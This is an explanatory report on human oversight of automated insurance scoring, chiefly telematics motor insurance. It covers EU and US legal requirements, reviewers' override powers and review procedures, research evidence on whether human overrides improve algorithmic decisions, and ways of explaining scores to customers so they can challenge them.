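From December 2027, EU law will also regulate the software used by people who review life and health insurance prices. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular case, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the insurer that uses the system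 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to review every decision. A life insurer could comply by having a trained underwriter monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong. Under the approach in the British guidance, decisions the underwriter did not examine would still count as solely automated, and those applicants could ask for human intervention.

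Insurers that use older statistical methods may argue that Article 14 doesn't cover them. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) cites European Commission guidelines that exclude long-established methods such as linear and logistic regression from the definition of an AI system. Poisson regression is closely related to both. But EIOPA adds that existing insurance law requires adequate, proportionate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

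### Four powers

A reviewer may need to correct data, exclude an event, depart from the score or suspend the model for a class of cases. The effects of these actions can differ considerably, as in the case of the invented driver who has a score of 58.5 and a policy that allows cancellation below 60.

| Power | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct data | The map put her on a 30 mph side street when she was on a parallel road with a 50 mph limit. After the correction, her speed component rises from 45 to 50. | The score becomes 60.5 and the policy continues. |
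| Exclude an event | Dashcam footage shows that she braked hard to avoid a child. Without the event, her braking component rises from 60 to 65. | The score becomes 59.5, which is still too low. |
| Depart from the score | She was speeding to hospital with an injured passenger. | The score stays at 58.5, but the reviewer keeps the policy. |
| Suspend the model for a class of cases | An app update records phone use whenever the satnav gives an instruction. | The insurer cancels no policy because of a score from that version until it has fixed the fault. |

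The emergency stop shows why a reviewer may need more than one power. She can reasonably exclude the stop from the score, but the policy still faces cancellation, so she also has to decide whether a difference of half a point justifies cancelling it.

Excluding events also creates a statistical problem. The insurer fitted its model to everyone's hard braking, including justified stops that nobody challenged. Justified stops may be more common among people who drive on busy streets, where claims are also more likely. If so, removing them only for drivers who complain makes those drivers look slightly safer than others who drive the same way. Excluding one event hardly matters, but an insurer that excludes thousands should test whether the model still predicts claims accurately.

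The fourth power also helps customers who never complain. If the faulty update affected 10,000 people and 5% of them challenged their scores, individual review could help 500 and leave the other 9,500 with wrong data. A reviewer of individual cases shouldn't usually be able to suspend a model on her own, since suspending it affects thousands of policies, but she needs a quick way to reach someone who can. Similarly, the ICO wants organisations to monitor review results, because the system itself may have a fault if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge.

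During a suspension, the insurer needs a substitute for the suspect score. It could give everyone a neutral score, as most Maryland insurers do for unmonitored drivers, but careful drivers might then lose a discount. Keeping each customer's last reliable score would usually be fairer.

### Limits on the reviewer's discretion

If a reviewer forgives one driver for speeding to hospital, she should forgive another in the same circumstances. Otherwise the outcome depends on who reviews the case, and people who complain confidently pay less than people who don't know they can ask. The law also limits her choices. A reviewer who believes women's explanations more readily than men's is discriminating by sex. In Britain, since January 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority has barred home and motor insurers from quoting existing customers more at renewal than equivalent new customers would pay.

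American insurers have less freedom to change an individual price. Most states require car insurers to file their rates and rating rules with the regulator, sometimes for approval before use, and then to charge what the filed rules produce. Suppose a filing sets a premium of $1,600 for drivers who score 60 or more and adds 15% for lower scores. The driver with 58.5 pays $1,840. If a correction raises her score to 60.5, she pays $1,600 under the same filing. But if the reviewer leaves her score unchanged and offers her $1,700, the insurer is charging a price that its filing doesn't allow.

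States also generally prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A price difference is unfairly discriminatory if it doesn't fairly reflect a difference in expected losses and expenses. Two drivers with identical records and circumstances shouldn't pay different premiums because one of them argued with the insurer.

An insurer can still allow exceptions by including them in its filing. For example, it could file a rule that reviewers exclude hard braking when footage shows that the driver was avoiding a collision. A model law on insurers' use of credit scores, from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an organisation of state lawmakers, requires insurers to make reasonable exceptions, on request, for people whose credit suffered because of events such as serious illness, divorce or temporary unemployment. Under the model law, these exceptions don't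 breach the insurer's rate filing. A state could adopt a similar rule for telematics, though it would have to decide which circumstances justify dangerous driving rather than merely explain it.

Rate filings place less direct limits on a decision to keep a policy, because keeping the policy need not change its price. But some states also regulate underwriting rules, and an insurer that keeps one driver who scores below its threshold may have to explain why it cancelled another's policy.

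Commercial insurance leaves more room for judgement. Under a schedule rating plan, which the insurer also files, an underwriter can raise or lower a business's premium for features that the ordinary rates don't reflect, such as vehicle maintenance or staff training. The plan limits the total adjustment, often to 25% either way, though the limit varies by state. States commonly require the insurer to keep evidence for the adjustment on file.

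An underwriter might give a delivery fleet with a $200,000 premium an 8% credit ($16,000) because the company retrains drivers after repeated hard braking and has attendance records to prove it. She shouldn't give the credit for good braking scores that have already reduced the premium, because that would count the same evidence twice.

Schedule rating allows justified departures within filed limits. But an underwriter who wants to match a competitor's quote can choose the price first and look for reasons afterwards. The file is more convincing if it shows that she had the evidence before she set the price.

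### From challenge to reply

Under the draft guidance, an insurer must act on a request for human intervention without undue delay and within one month. It can take another two months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must explain the extension within the first month. EIOPA expects ordinary complaints procedures to be enough in most cases, so the insurer doesn't need a separate department. The complaints staff need access to the driving data and to someone who understands the data.

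A motor insurer could aim for a faster timetable, such as this one:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A complaints handler records the challenge, pauses the cancellation if possible and assigns a reviewer. |
| 3 | Technical staff give the reviewer the trip data, the map and any record of device faults. |
| 7 | The reviewer puts any remaining questions to the driver. |
| 14 | The reviewer decides the case and sends the driver the result, the reasons and instructions for taking it further. |
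| 28 | If the driver still disagrees, a senior underwriter gives a final answer. |

**One person should make the decision.** If the complaints handler relies on the technical team, and the technical team relies on the device supplier, each can assume that another has judged the case. The insurer should name a decision-maker in its own records before the review begins. That person can ask experts for advice, but has to decide whether their explanation makes sense.

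**The reviewer should not have made the original decision.** If software made it, she should also be independent of anyone who chose the threshold or would have to admit a fault. In Mr F's case, the tracking company insisted that its data were right, but the ombudsman did not accept this as proof. A small insurer may have no suitable reviewer. EIOPA allows insurers to outsource some oversight functions to independent companies, but the insurer remains responsible.

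**Escalation** should cover more than disagreement with the driver. A reviewer who finds a wrong speed limit in the map needs to tell whoever maintains it. She also needs a senior manager who can settle a dispute with the technical team before the deadline. EIOPA expects policy documents to set out staff responsibilities and escalation procedures, with the board responsible for the overall use of AI.

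**A stay of cancellation** keeps the policy running during the review. Without one, a driver who challenges a decision on the day she receives seven days' notice could lose her cover about 23 days before the one-month deadline. If the deadline is extended in full, the gap could reach nearly twelve weeks. The insurer can charge her for the extra cover and should wait for the result before recording a cancellation. Mr K ended his own policy to avoid declaring a cancellation, and a stay would give drivers like him a reason to wait.

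A reviewer may also discover something that counts against the driver. In Miss W's case, Advantage defended the cancellation by citing speeding events it had not mentioned at first. An insurer can use such evidence, but the reviewer should first show it to the driver and let her respond. Otherwise, she would be defending herself against a different accusation from the one that decided her case.

### The reviewer's identity

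An auditor needs to know who reviewed a case, to check that the person had the right training and authority and took no part in the original decision. A stable identifier for each reviewer also lets the auditor see whether any reviewer rejects every challenge or spends only a minute on each case. The insurer can give the auditor this information without telling the customer the reviewer's name.

A letter signed with the reviewer's name shows the customer that somebody accepts responsibility, and lets her direct questions to the person who knows her case. Naming reviewers may also make them more careful. But a driver who has just lost her insurance may be very angry, and a full name can be enough to find someone's social media accounts or home address. A reviewer who fears harassment might also give in to an aggressive customer whose score was correct.

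EU case law gives some support to withholding names. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the Court of Justice held that a person's right of access to their data does not normally include the identities of employees who consulted the data on the bank's instructions, unless the person needs the names to exercise their rights effectively. Even then, the employees' rights must be taken into account.

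By default, an insurer could give the driver the reviewer's job title, a case number and a direct way to reply, and keep the reviewer's full name in its records. Reviewers who are comfortable with it could also sign with their first name. A driver who suspects that the same person made the original decision and reviewed it could ask the insurer whether they were different people, without learning either name.

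## Do human overrides improve decisions?

A reviewer can have enough time, authority and data and still replace a sound score with a worse decision. To find out whether overrides help, researchers have to compare what the score would do alone, what the person would do alone, and what the person does after seeing the score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews such comparisons in courts, where judges see scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. A score may predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions, for instance because they ignore it.

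A reviewer may also have private information, meaning facts the model doesn't contain. For example, the reviewer might learn that a driver has given up the night job that lowered her score. But reviewers also react to things that are only weakly related to risk, such as a confident telephone manner. Overrides make predictions more accurate only if the useful information outweighs these distractions.

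Human overrides can improve one of accuracy, consistency and fairness while worsening another. Suppose a score wrongly marks 50 men and 50 women for cancellation, and a reviewer overrides it for 30 of the men but only 10 of the women. If she makes no new mistakes, wrongful cancellations fall from 100 to 60, but 40 of those 60 affect women. If a colleague with the same files would have overridden the score for a different 40 drivers, the reviews are also inconsistent.

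### Underwriters and lenders

A noise audit gives several professionals identical cases and measures how much their answers differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote a book on such inconsistency, and two of them ran a noise audit for an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts on identical claims. The three asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, and the median answer was 10%.

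If the 55% difference is relative to the average of two quotes, one underwriter might ask £725 and another £1,275 for the same policy. The audit measured only how much underwriters at one company disagreed, so it can't show which price was right. The underwriters were also setting prices, not reviewing a computed score.

Such differences usually stay hidden because nobody prices the same customer twice. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes an exception. A longtime customer of a financial services firm accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices and received such different quotes that the customer went to a competitor.

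Inconsistency can make decisions worse even when people use the right information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of bail decisions in which a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than them at reducing crime, probably because it kept their general approach but dropped the variation from case to case.

People can also agree with each other and be wrong. *Behavioral Professionals* (Rubinstein, 2023) examines an Israeli insurer of commercial vehicles that sold about 175,000 policies between 2013 and 2020. Before each renewal, the insurer's analysts graded the policy "Go" (renew on the same terms) or "No Go". They reacted strongly to recent claims, although these predicted almost nothing once Rubinstein accounted for the customer's longer history. For almost half of the "No Go" policies, the analysts recommended refusing comprehensive cover rather than charging more.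 Owners of a single old vehicle suffered most, because one bad year weighs more in a short record than in that of a large fleet. A telematics reviewer could make the same mistake after reading about one alarming trip.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment in which car loan applications were randomly assigned to a person or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, though the two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The working-paper version (Jansen and colleagues, 2020) gives a sample of 140,000 applications and adds that the algorithm's loans carried higher interest rates. Some of the extra profit may therefore have come from charging borrowers more, so it is weak evidence that the algorithm's decisions were fairer.

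### Judges who override a recommendation

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in which 62 bail judges in an American city decided whether to release a defendant before trial. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including over half of those where it recommended detention.

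A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people. The three economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss a hearing or face a new arrest. If 14 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated lowest-risk would have done so, her overrides have made the decisions less accurate.

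But the algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore estimate the missing behaviour from the results of judges who released more people.

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The successful judges used the recorded facts in much the same way as their colleagues but made better use of private information. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors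 such as race. The less successful judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing about a different defendant's violent offence.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report on a randomised trial of another bail score, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who hadn't seen it. The score alone would have been harsher and made more mistakes than unaided judgment. Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* that a 2023 analysis of the trial evaluated only one judge, so it is weak evidence of how other judges would respond. Still, the contrast with Angelova and colleagues' results suggests that the value of an override depends on the score's quality as well as on the judge.

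Even if every score is correct, overrides can be unfair when reviewers depart from the score more readily for some groups than for others with the same score (selective override). Albright (2023) found that recommending lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges did not all follow the recommendations equally. An insurer would have the same problem if its reviewers accepted a hospital emergency as an excuse more often from middle-aged drivers than from teenagers.

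People sometimes override a score for reasons other than prediction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores. A judge may reasonably think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, even if the younger defendant is more likely to reoffend. Similarly, an insurer may excuse a driver for speeding to hospital without believing that she will make fewer claims. Claims data can test an override based on a prediction, but they can't show whether the insurer should have been lenient.

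### Child-welfare staff and wrong scores

Staff at child-protection hotlines decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home reached 18, staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

A software fault then put wrong data into some of the scores, often by returning zeros where a family had a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with those the system should have shown, using a sample of 11,802 reports.

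Staff investigated 66% of all cases the system flagged for investigation, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The difference was larger when the fault made scores too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, as social workers later provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

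De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. An insurer can give reviewers the original trip data, but a reviewer who has only ever worked with scores may not know how to interpret the trip data.

The study is limited evidence that people catch errors. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and staff still investigated more than half of the cases that the system had wrongly put in the top category. The study also doesn't show that staff noticed the wrong scores, because someone who relied on the records and paid little attention to the score would have produced the same pattern. Staff could therefore make good decisions in individual cases without discovering the fault, which went on affecting other cases.

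Grimon and Mills, in a paper revised in February 2026, provide stronger evidence from a randomised trial of a similar score in another American county. Teams of about five social workers could consult the score for a randomly selected group of families. The sample size was 4,681, and the teams used the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

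The teams did not choose which families to investigate by score alone. The gains were largest in complex cases, and the teams' notes suggest that having the score gave them more time to discuss recent changes in the family. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but the reductions were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They could not test this directly because letting an algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible. The trial is therefore good evidence that the score helped the staff, but less direct evidence that the staff were right when they departed from it.

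### Too much trust and too little

De-Arteaga and colleagues divide mistakes from automation bias into errors of omission and commission. A reviewer makes an error of omission if she overlooks a badly fitted telematics box because the system raised no alert. She makes an error of commission if she cancels a policy over a reading of 125 mph without checking whether the car can go that fast. People can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a useful score after seeing it make mistakes.

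Researchers disagree about how common automation bias is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of it in the evidence on courts, and cite Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the Virginia scores had less influence over time. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found a different pattern among American immigration officers after their risk tool stopped recommending release in June 2017 and so recommended detention much more often. The officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they released someone. This could be automation bias, but the officers may also have taken the change as an instruction.

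In an experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's research team, reports that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The team concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

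A reviewer may also follow a score because it protects her from blame. In a later version of her bail study, Albright found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She suggests that judges expected less blame for mistakes when they could point to the recommendation. An insurance reviewer could face the same incentive. Few people will question her if she cancels a policy in line with the score, but if she overrides the score to keep a driver who then causes a serious crash, the override is recorded under her name.

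Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but the rate of misconduct hardly changed. An insurer that criticises its reviewers after every crash may likewise get more cancellations without better decisions.

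The type of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly covered diagnosis, where a person could in principle establish the truth, such as whether an aircraft has a fault. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly covered forecasts. A telematics reviewer does both when she checks whether a car was on a particular road and estimates how many claims its driver will make. She could therefore trust a speed reading too much and the risk estimate too little.

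### Faulty inputs and hunches

A reviewer can usually check a suspected input error within days. If the map gives a speed limit of 30 mph and a dated photograph of the road sign shows 50, two reviewers should reach the same answer. The model still calculates the score from the corrected input, so the driver benefits from whatever the model does well and the reviewer doesn't have to predict anything.

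A reviewer who thinks a driver is safer than the score suggests is making a competing forecast, and she has little chance to learn whether her forecasts are accurate. In the earlier example, drivers without an extreme braking event averaged 0.10 claims a year, and those with one averaged 0.122. Suppose a reviewer decides that 200 drivers with such events are as safe as the first group. They will make about 20 claims in a year if she is right and about 24 if she is wrong. Chance alone typically moves either total by four or five claims, so she can't tell from the total whether she was right. She would need about 1,900 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

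The noise audit suggests that her colleagues will have different hunches. Each will remember a driver whose high risk score they overrode and who never crashed, but that is weak evidence that the override was right, because even most high-risk drivers make no claim in a given year.

Even when the input data are accurate, a reviewer may have relevant information that the model lacks. If it can be checked, it is more reliable than an impression that a driver "sounded responsible". For example, if a driver shows that she stopped delivering takeaways in March, her January trip data are accurate but may be a poor guide to next year. The reviewer can verify the change of job, and the insurer can compare delivery drivers' claims with those of other drivers. The insurer should also check that the model hasn't already counted the change through lower mileage or fewer late trips.

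Corrections can make the overall treatment of drivers unfair, even when each one is right, if reviewers look for errors only when they dislike the result. For example, they might check the map data for every sympathetic driver and never for the others.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that many laws let governments use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them. If people can't do this job, he writes, these laws reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without addressing the harm. The reviewer then makes a faulty system look acceptable and can take the blame when it fails.

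If a person reviews the score before a policy is cancelled, the insurer can argue that the decision isn't solely automated and that drivers have no right to human intervention. If the reviewer approves almost every cancellation but the records make her work look convincing, drivers may lose a legal protection and get nothing useful in return.

Human reviewers sometimes improve decisions. The Allegheny staff made better decisions than they would have by following the faulty scores, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's study appear to have done better than the algorithm would have alone. Removing the reviewer also wouldn't repair a faulty score. If an outsider hadn't examined his data, Mr F would still have a cancellation on his record because of a speed his car could not reach.

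This is a good reason to keep a right of review, but human oversight doesn't justify using a bad system. Green instead proposes that an agency first show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and also produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. An insurer could meet both demands and still let drivers challenge individual results. It would have to test the score and the reviewers separately, because good performance by one doesn't make up for poor performance by the other.

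### How far the findings apply to telematics

None of these studies tested overrides of telematics scores. The insurance studies examined prices and grades that underwriters set themselves, and the studies of people using scores come from courts and public services.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding about access to original records probably applies best to insurance, because a telematics reviewer can also compare a score with the data behind it. But the Allegheny staff also got new information about every family from the call itself. An insurance reviewer who checks a cancellation before the notice goes out has no such call, and a wrong speed limit may look normal in the trip data.

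The bail results are more relevant to that kind of check than to a review after a challenge. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A reviewer with a driver's dashcam footage or repair invoice has better private information than most of those judges had. Drivers who challenge a score are also more likely than others to have found a real error, though some will just be more persistent.

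The 21% fall in injuries is weak evidence of how much an insurer could gain. The teams in Grimon and Mills's study had limited staff and had to choose which families to visit, so their main achievement was to direct investigations to the children who needed them. An insurer doesn't have to ration corrections. If 500 drivers show that the map was wrong, the insurer can correct all 500 scores.

Insurers also have a financial interest that judges and social workers lack. A reviewer may feel pressure to keep a customer who insures three cars and a house, and to let a less profitable one go. Overrides made for this reason could raise the insurer's profit while treating equally risky drivers less consistently, so profit is a poor measure of whether human review improves decisions.

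Researchers studying telematics overrides would face the same missing-data problem as the bail study. After an insurer cancels a policy, any later claims go to another company, and the first insurer never learns whether the driver was as risky as her score indicated. It could learn more by continuing to insure a random sample of borderline drivers, but it would have to exclude those whose driving seriously endangers others.

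## How much must a person be told in order to challenge a score?

A driver who disputes a score usually has to supply evidence that it is wrong, so she needs to know what the insurer recorded. "Your driving score is too low" gives her nothing to check. If the insurer tells her it recorded her at 48 mph in a 30 mph zone on Mill Lane at 8:14 last Tuesday, she can go there and photograph the speed-limit sign.

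### Events, reasons, method and model

An insurer can disclose to a driver the events it recorded, the reasons for her score, its general scoring method or the model itself. Each would help her find different errors.

| Disclosure | Example | What a driver could find |
|---|---|---|
| Events recorded | 48 mph in a 30 mph zone, with the time and place | A false reading, an outdated speed limit or a journey she made as a passenger |
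| Reasons for this result | Night driving took the most points off her score | A reason that can't be right, because she only drives by day |
| General method | Driving between 10pm and 4am lowers the score, which covers the last 90 days | A journey that ended at 9:50pm but counted as night driving, or one from five months ago |
| The model | Speed counts for 40% of the score and braking for 20% | A mistake in the arithmetic |

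The list of events is probably most useful in an ordinary dispute, because a driver can compare it with her memory, a dashcam or a road sign. But if the list has 40 events, she also needs to know how much each one affected her score. Otherwise she might spend a weekend disproving a harsh-braking event that lowered her score by a tenth of a point.

Even the complete model wouldn't tell her whether night driving predicts claims.

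### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

When CK asked how the company had assessed her, it gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score suggested her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain more. The company went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It still told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided she had been told enough.

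CK challenged the city's decision, and a Viennese court asked an expert what information she needed. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

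The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, clear enough for her to give her point of view and contest the decision. The company must explain even if its system is complicated. It can't satisfy the duty by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

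The company also had to explain why the score it gave CK differed from the assessment behind the refusal. The judgment doesn't bind British courts, but it provides a useful test of any insurer's explanation, which is whether the driver could use that explanation to argue that the decision was wrong.

Experience in Germany supports the court's doubts about formulas. In 2022 the credit agency SCHUFA still kept its formula secret, although it had just launched a simulator covering 1,800 combinations of factors (Basic Thinking, 2022). In March 2026 it introduced a score that people can calculate themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). The new score uses twelve criteria, whereas IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* counts 250 in the old one. SCHUFA therefore made its score easier to explain partly by using fewer criteria.

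The consumer federation vzbv (2026) still collected complaints from people who were confused because their rating had dropped from excellent to good or lower, although their finances hadn't changed. The complaints can't show how common this was, but they suggest that publishing a formula has a limit, because people can use it to calculate today's score but not to understand why last year's formula gave them a better one. A motor insurer that changes its formula could score the same trips with both versions and tell each driver how much of the change in their score came from the new formula.

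### How much each factor contributed

A feature attribution divides a result among the inputs that produced it. In an additive attribution, the contributions add up to the gap between the person's result and a baseline, such as the average customer's score:

score = average score + contribution of speed + contribution of braking + …

Suppose the average customer scores 74, while the invented driver from earlier scores 58.5. Speed has a weight of 40%, and her speed component is 45 against an average of 70, so speed takes 0.4 × (70 − 45) = 10 points off her score relative to the average. If braking takes off 2 points, time of day 1.5, and phone use and cornering 1 each, the five components together account for the whole gap of 15.5 points.

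The calculation is harder when a model multiplies effects, as the claim-frequency model does, because a factor's contribution then depends on the order in which factors are removed. In the study by Fernandes Machado and Huang, the model predicted 0.22 claims a year for one high-risk driver, and 0.12 for the same driver without the extreme acceleration and braking events. Removing the acceleration event first lowers the prediction by 0.04, which leaves 0.06 for braking. Removing the braking event first lowers it by about 0.073, which leaves only 0.027 for acceleration.

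A popular method called SHAP averages over all possible orders. For these two events, it assigns about 0.033 to acceleration and 0.067 to braking. Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to the inputs and fits a simple linear model to the results.

SHAP and LIME can explain the same prediction differently. Fernandes Machado and Huang applied both to a flood-loss model's prediction that a property owner would lose 40% of the insured value. SHAP's ten most important factors included whether the building was elevated, but LIME's did not. EIOPA lets insurers use such tools but expects them to document and address the tools' limitations.

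Six of the ten entries on each list were facts the owner couldn't change, such as the building's age, or couldn't know before a flood. The researchers count this as a weakness, which it is for someone who wants to pay less. But it can help someone who wants to challenge the result, because a driver who can't change her age can still notice that the insurer has it wrong.

### What would have changed the result

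A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a better result, such as the extra 3.75 points for speed that would have saved the invented driver's policy.

Fernandes Machado and Huang want such recommendations to be valid, actionable and reliable. A valid recommendation lowers the model's prediction to the target. An actionable one involves changing only things the person can control. A reliable one is also likely to bring the person's actual claims within the target.

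They tested this on the nine-feature telematics model described earlier, treating only its three driving features (rush-hour pattern, extreme acceleration and extreme braking) as actionable. The target was a 10% lower prediction.

To test reliability, they used a technique called conformal prediction. They fitted the model on 60% of the policies, then compared its predictions with the actual claims on another 30%. The size of the errors gave them a margin to add to each new prediction, with a wider margin for types of driver about whom the model was less certain. A recommendation passed only if the prediction plus the margin still met the target. For the high-risk driver, the target was 0.20 claims a year:

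| Change | Predicted claims a year | Upper bound at 80% confidence | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.39 | |
| No extreme acceleration | 0.18 | 0.35 | No |
| No extreme acceleration or braking | 0.12 | 0.24 | No |
| No rush-hour driving or extreme braking | 0.10 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Morning instead of evening rush hour, and no extreme acceleration or braking | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |

They then compared four ways of finding recommendations for 1,000 drivers. WhatIf searches for similar policyholders with low enough predictions. NICE picks one such policyholder and changes the driver's features one at a time to match theirs. MOC generates many candidates and keeps those that best balance several aims, such as changing few features and staying close to real cases. DiCE searches for a varied set of options.

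| Method | Valid | Reliable at 80% confidence | Average number of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatIf | 100% | 3.34% | 1.48 |
| NICE | 100% | 3.78% | 1.22 |
| MOC | 74% | 0.23% | 1.09 |
| DiCE | 100% | 2.98% | 1.60 |

The reliable recommendations involved changing more features, an average of 2.69 out of three compared with 1.40 without the reliability test, but they lowered predicted claims by 61% instead of 26%. At 95% confidence, no more than about 1% of any method's recommendations were reliable.

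An insurer that prices from the prediction would charge less after any valid change, as long as it kept the same model. The more than 96% of recommendations that failed the reliability test could therefore still lower a premium. The test is also strict. If the prediction of 0.18 is right, that driver has an 84% chance of a claim-free year under the Poisson formula, which would meet the target, yet the recommendation fails. The results come from one synthetic dataset, and the statistical guarantee doesn't certify any individual recommendation.

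Some drivers also can't act on changes labelled "actionable". A self-employed driver may be able to avoid the rush hour, but a nurse whose shift ends at 5pm can't, even if the recommendation to do so is valid and reliable.

### Advice and evidence

A counterfactual explanation assumes that the insurer's data are right. Suppose a badly fitted telematics box records extreme braking whenever the car hits a pothole. The insurer's explanation will then advise the driver to brake more gently, which she already does. She needs the time and place of each event to see that they all happened on the same potholed road.

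In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU separated the right to an explanation from the right to check the accuracy of one's data. An EU driver can ask for both. Her rights to see and correct her data aren't limited to automated decisions.

An insurer can also make counterfactual explanations useful for a challenge by calculating what the driver's score would have been without a particular event, rather than how she could behave differently. If her score would have been 60.5 and the minimum is 60, she knows that the event is worth disputing. Miss W's ombudsman had to decide without such a calculation.

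### What an auditor or ombudsman needs

CK could see that something was wrong because the score she received contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false but plausible score, she would have had no way to tell. An auditor with the model and the stored data can rerun the calculation and compare the result with what the company told the customer.

There is good reason to tell an auditor more than a customer. EIOPA expects insurers to be able to give supervisors and auditors a comprehensive explanation of how an AI system works, and to give customers, on request, a simple, non-technical explanation of how it influences decisions that materially affect them. The Financial Ombudsman Service similarly sees scoring weights that the driver doesn't.

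But fuller disclosure to an ombudsman can't replace disclosure to the driver. The ombudsman examines only the cases that people bring, and usually only the points they raise. Mr B suspected his telematics box but didn't identify a wrong reading, and he lost his case.

New York's insurance regulator has tried to make explanations to customers more specific through a circular on AI and external consumer data, adopted on 11 July 2024 (Debevoise, *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data*, 2024). Under the circular, the law firm Katten explains, an insurer should detail all the information behind an adverse decision, including its source, and can't justify a vague explanation by saying that a supplier's algorithm is secret. Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the insurer should also tell customers that they can request the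 specific data and whom to contact. However, an insurer that collects its own driving data and prices with an ordinary regression might argue that the circular doesn't apply.

### Whether explanations help people cheat

Fernandes Machado and Huang warn that people who know which values lower a premium may change what they report without becoming any safer. This is a bigger problem for questions about mileage than for sensor data. A driver could still avoid being recorded by leaving her phone at home on a Saturday night, but she could do that without having her score explained.

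It is more worrying if drivers improve their scores by driving less safely. A driver who knows that hard braking costs points, for example, may drive through a yellow light instead of stopping. Tesla, which also sells car insurance, changed its score so that hard braking no longer counted when the car detected a yellow light, according to the fan site Tesmanian. The change removes the incentive to keep going, whereas keeping the rule secret would only have hidden that incentive from some drivers.

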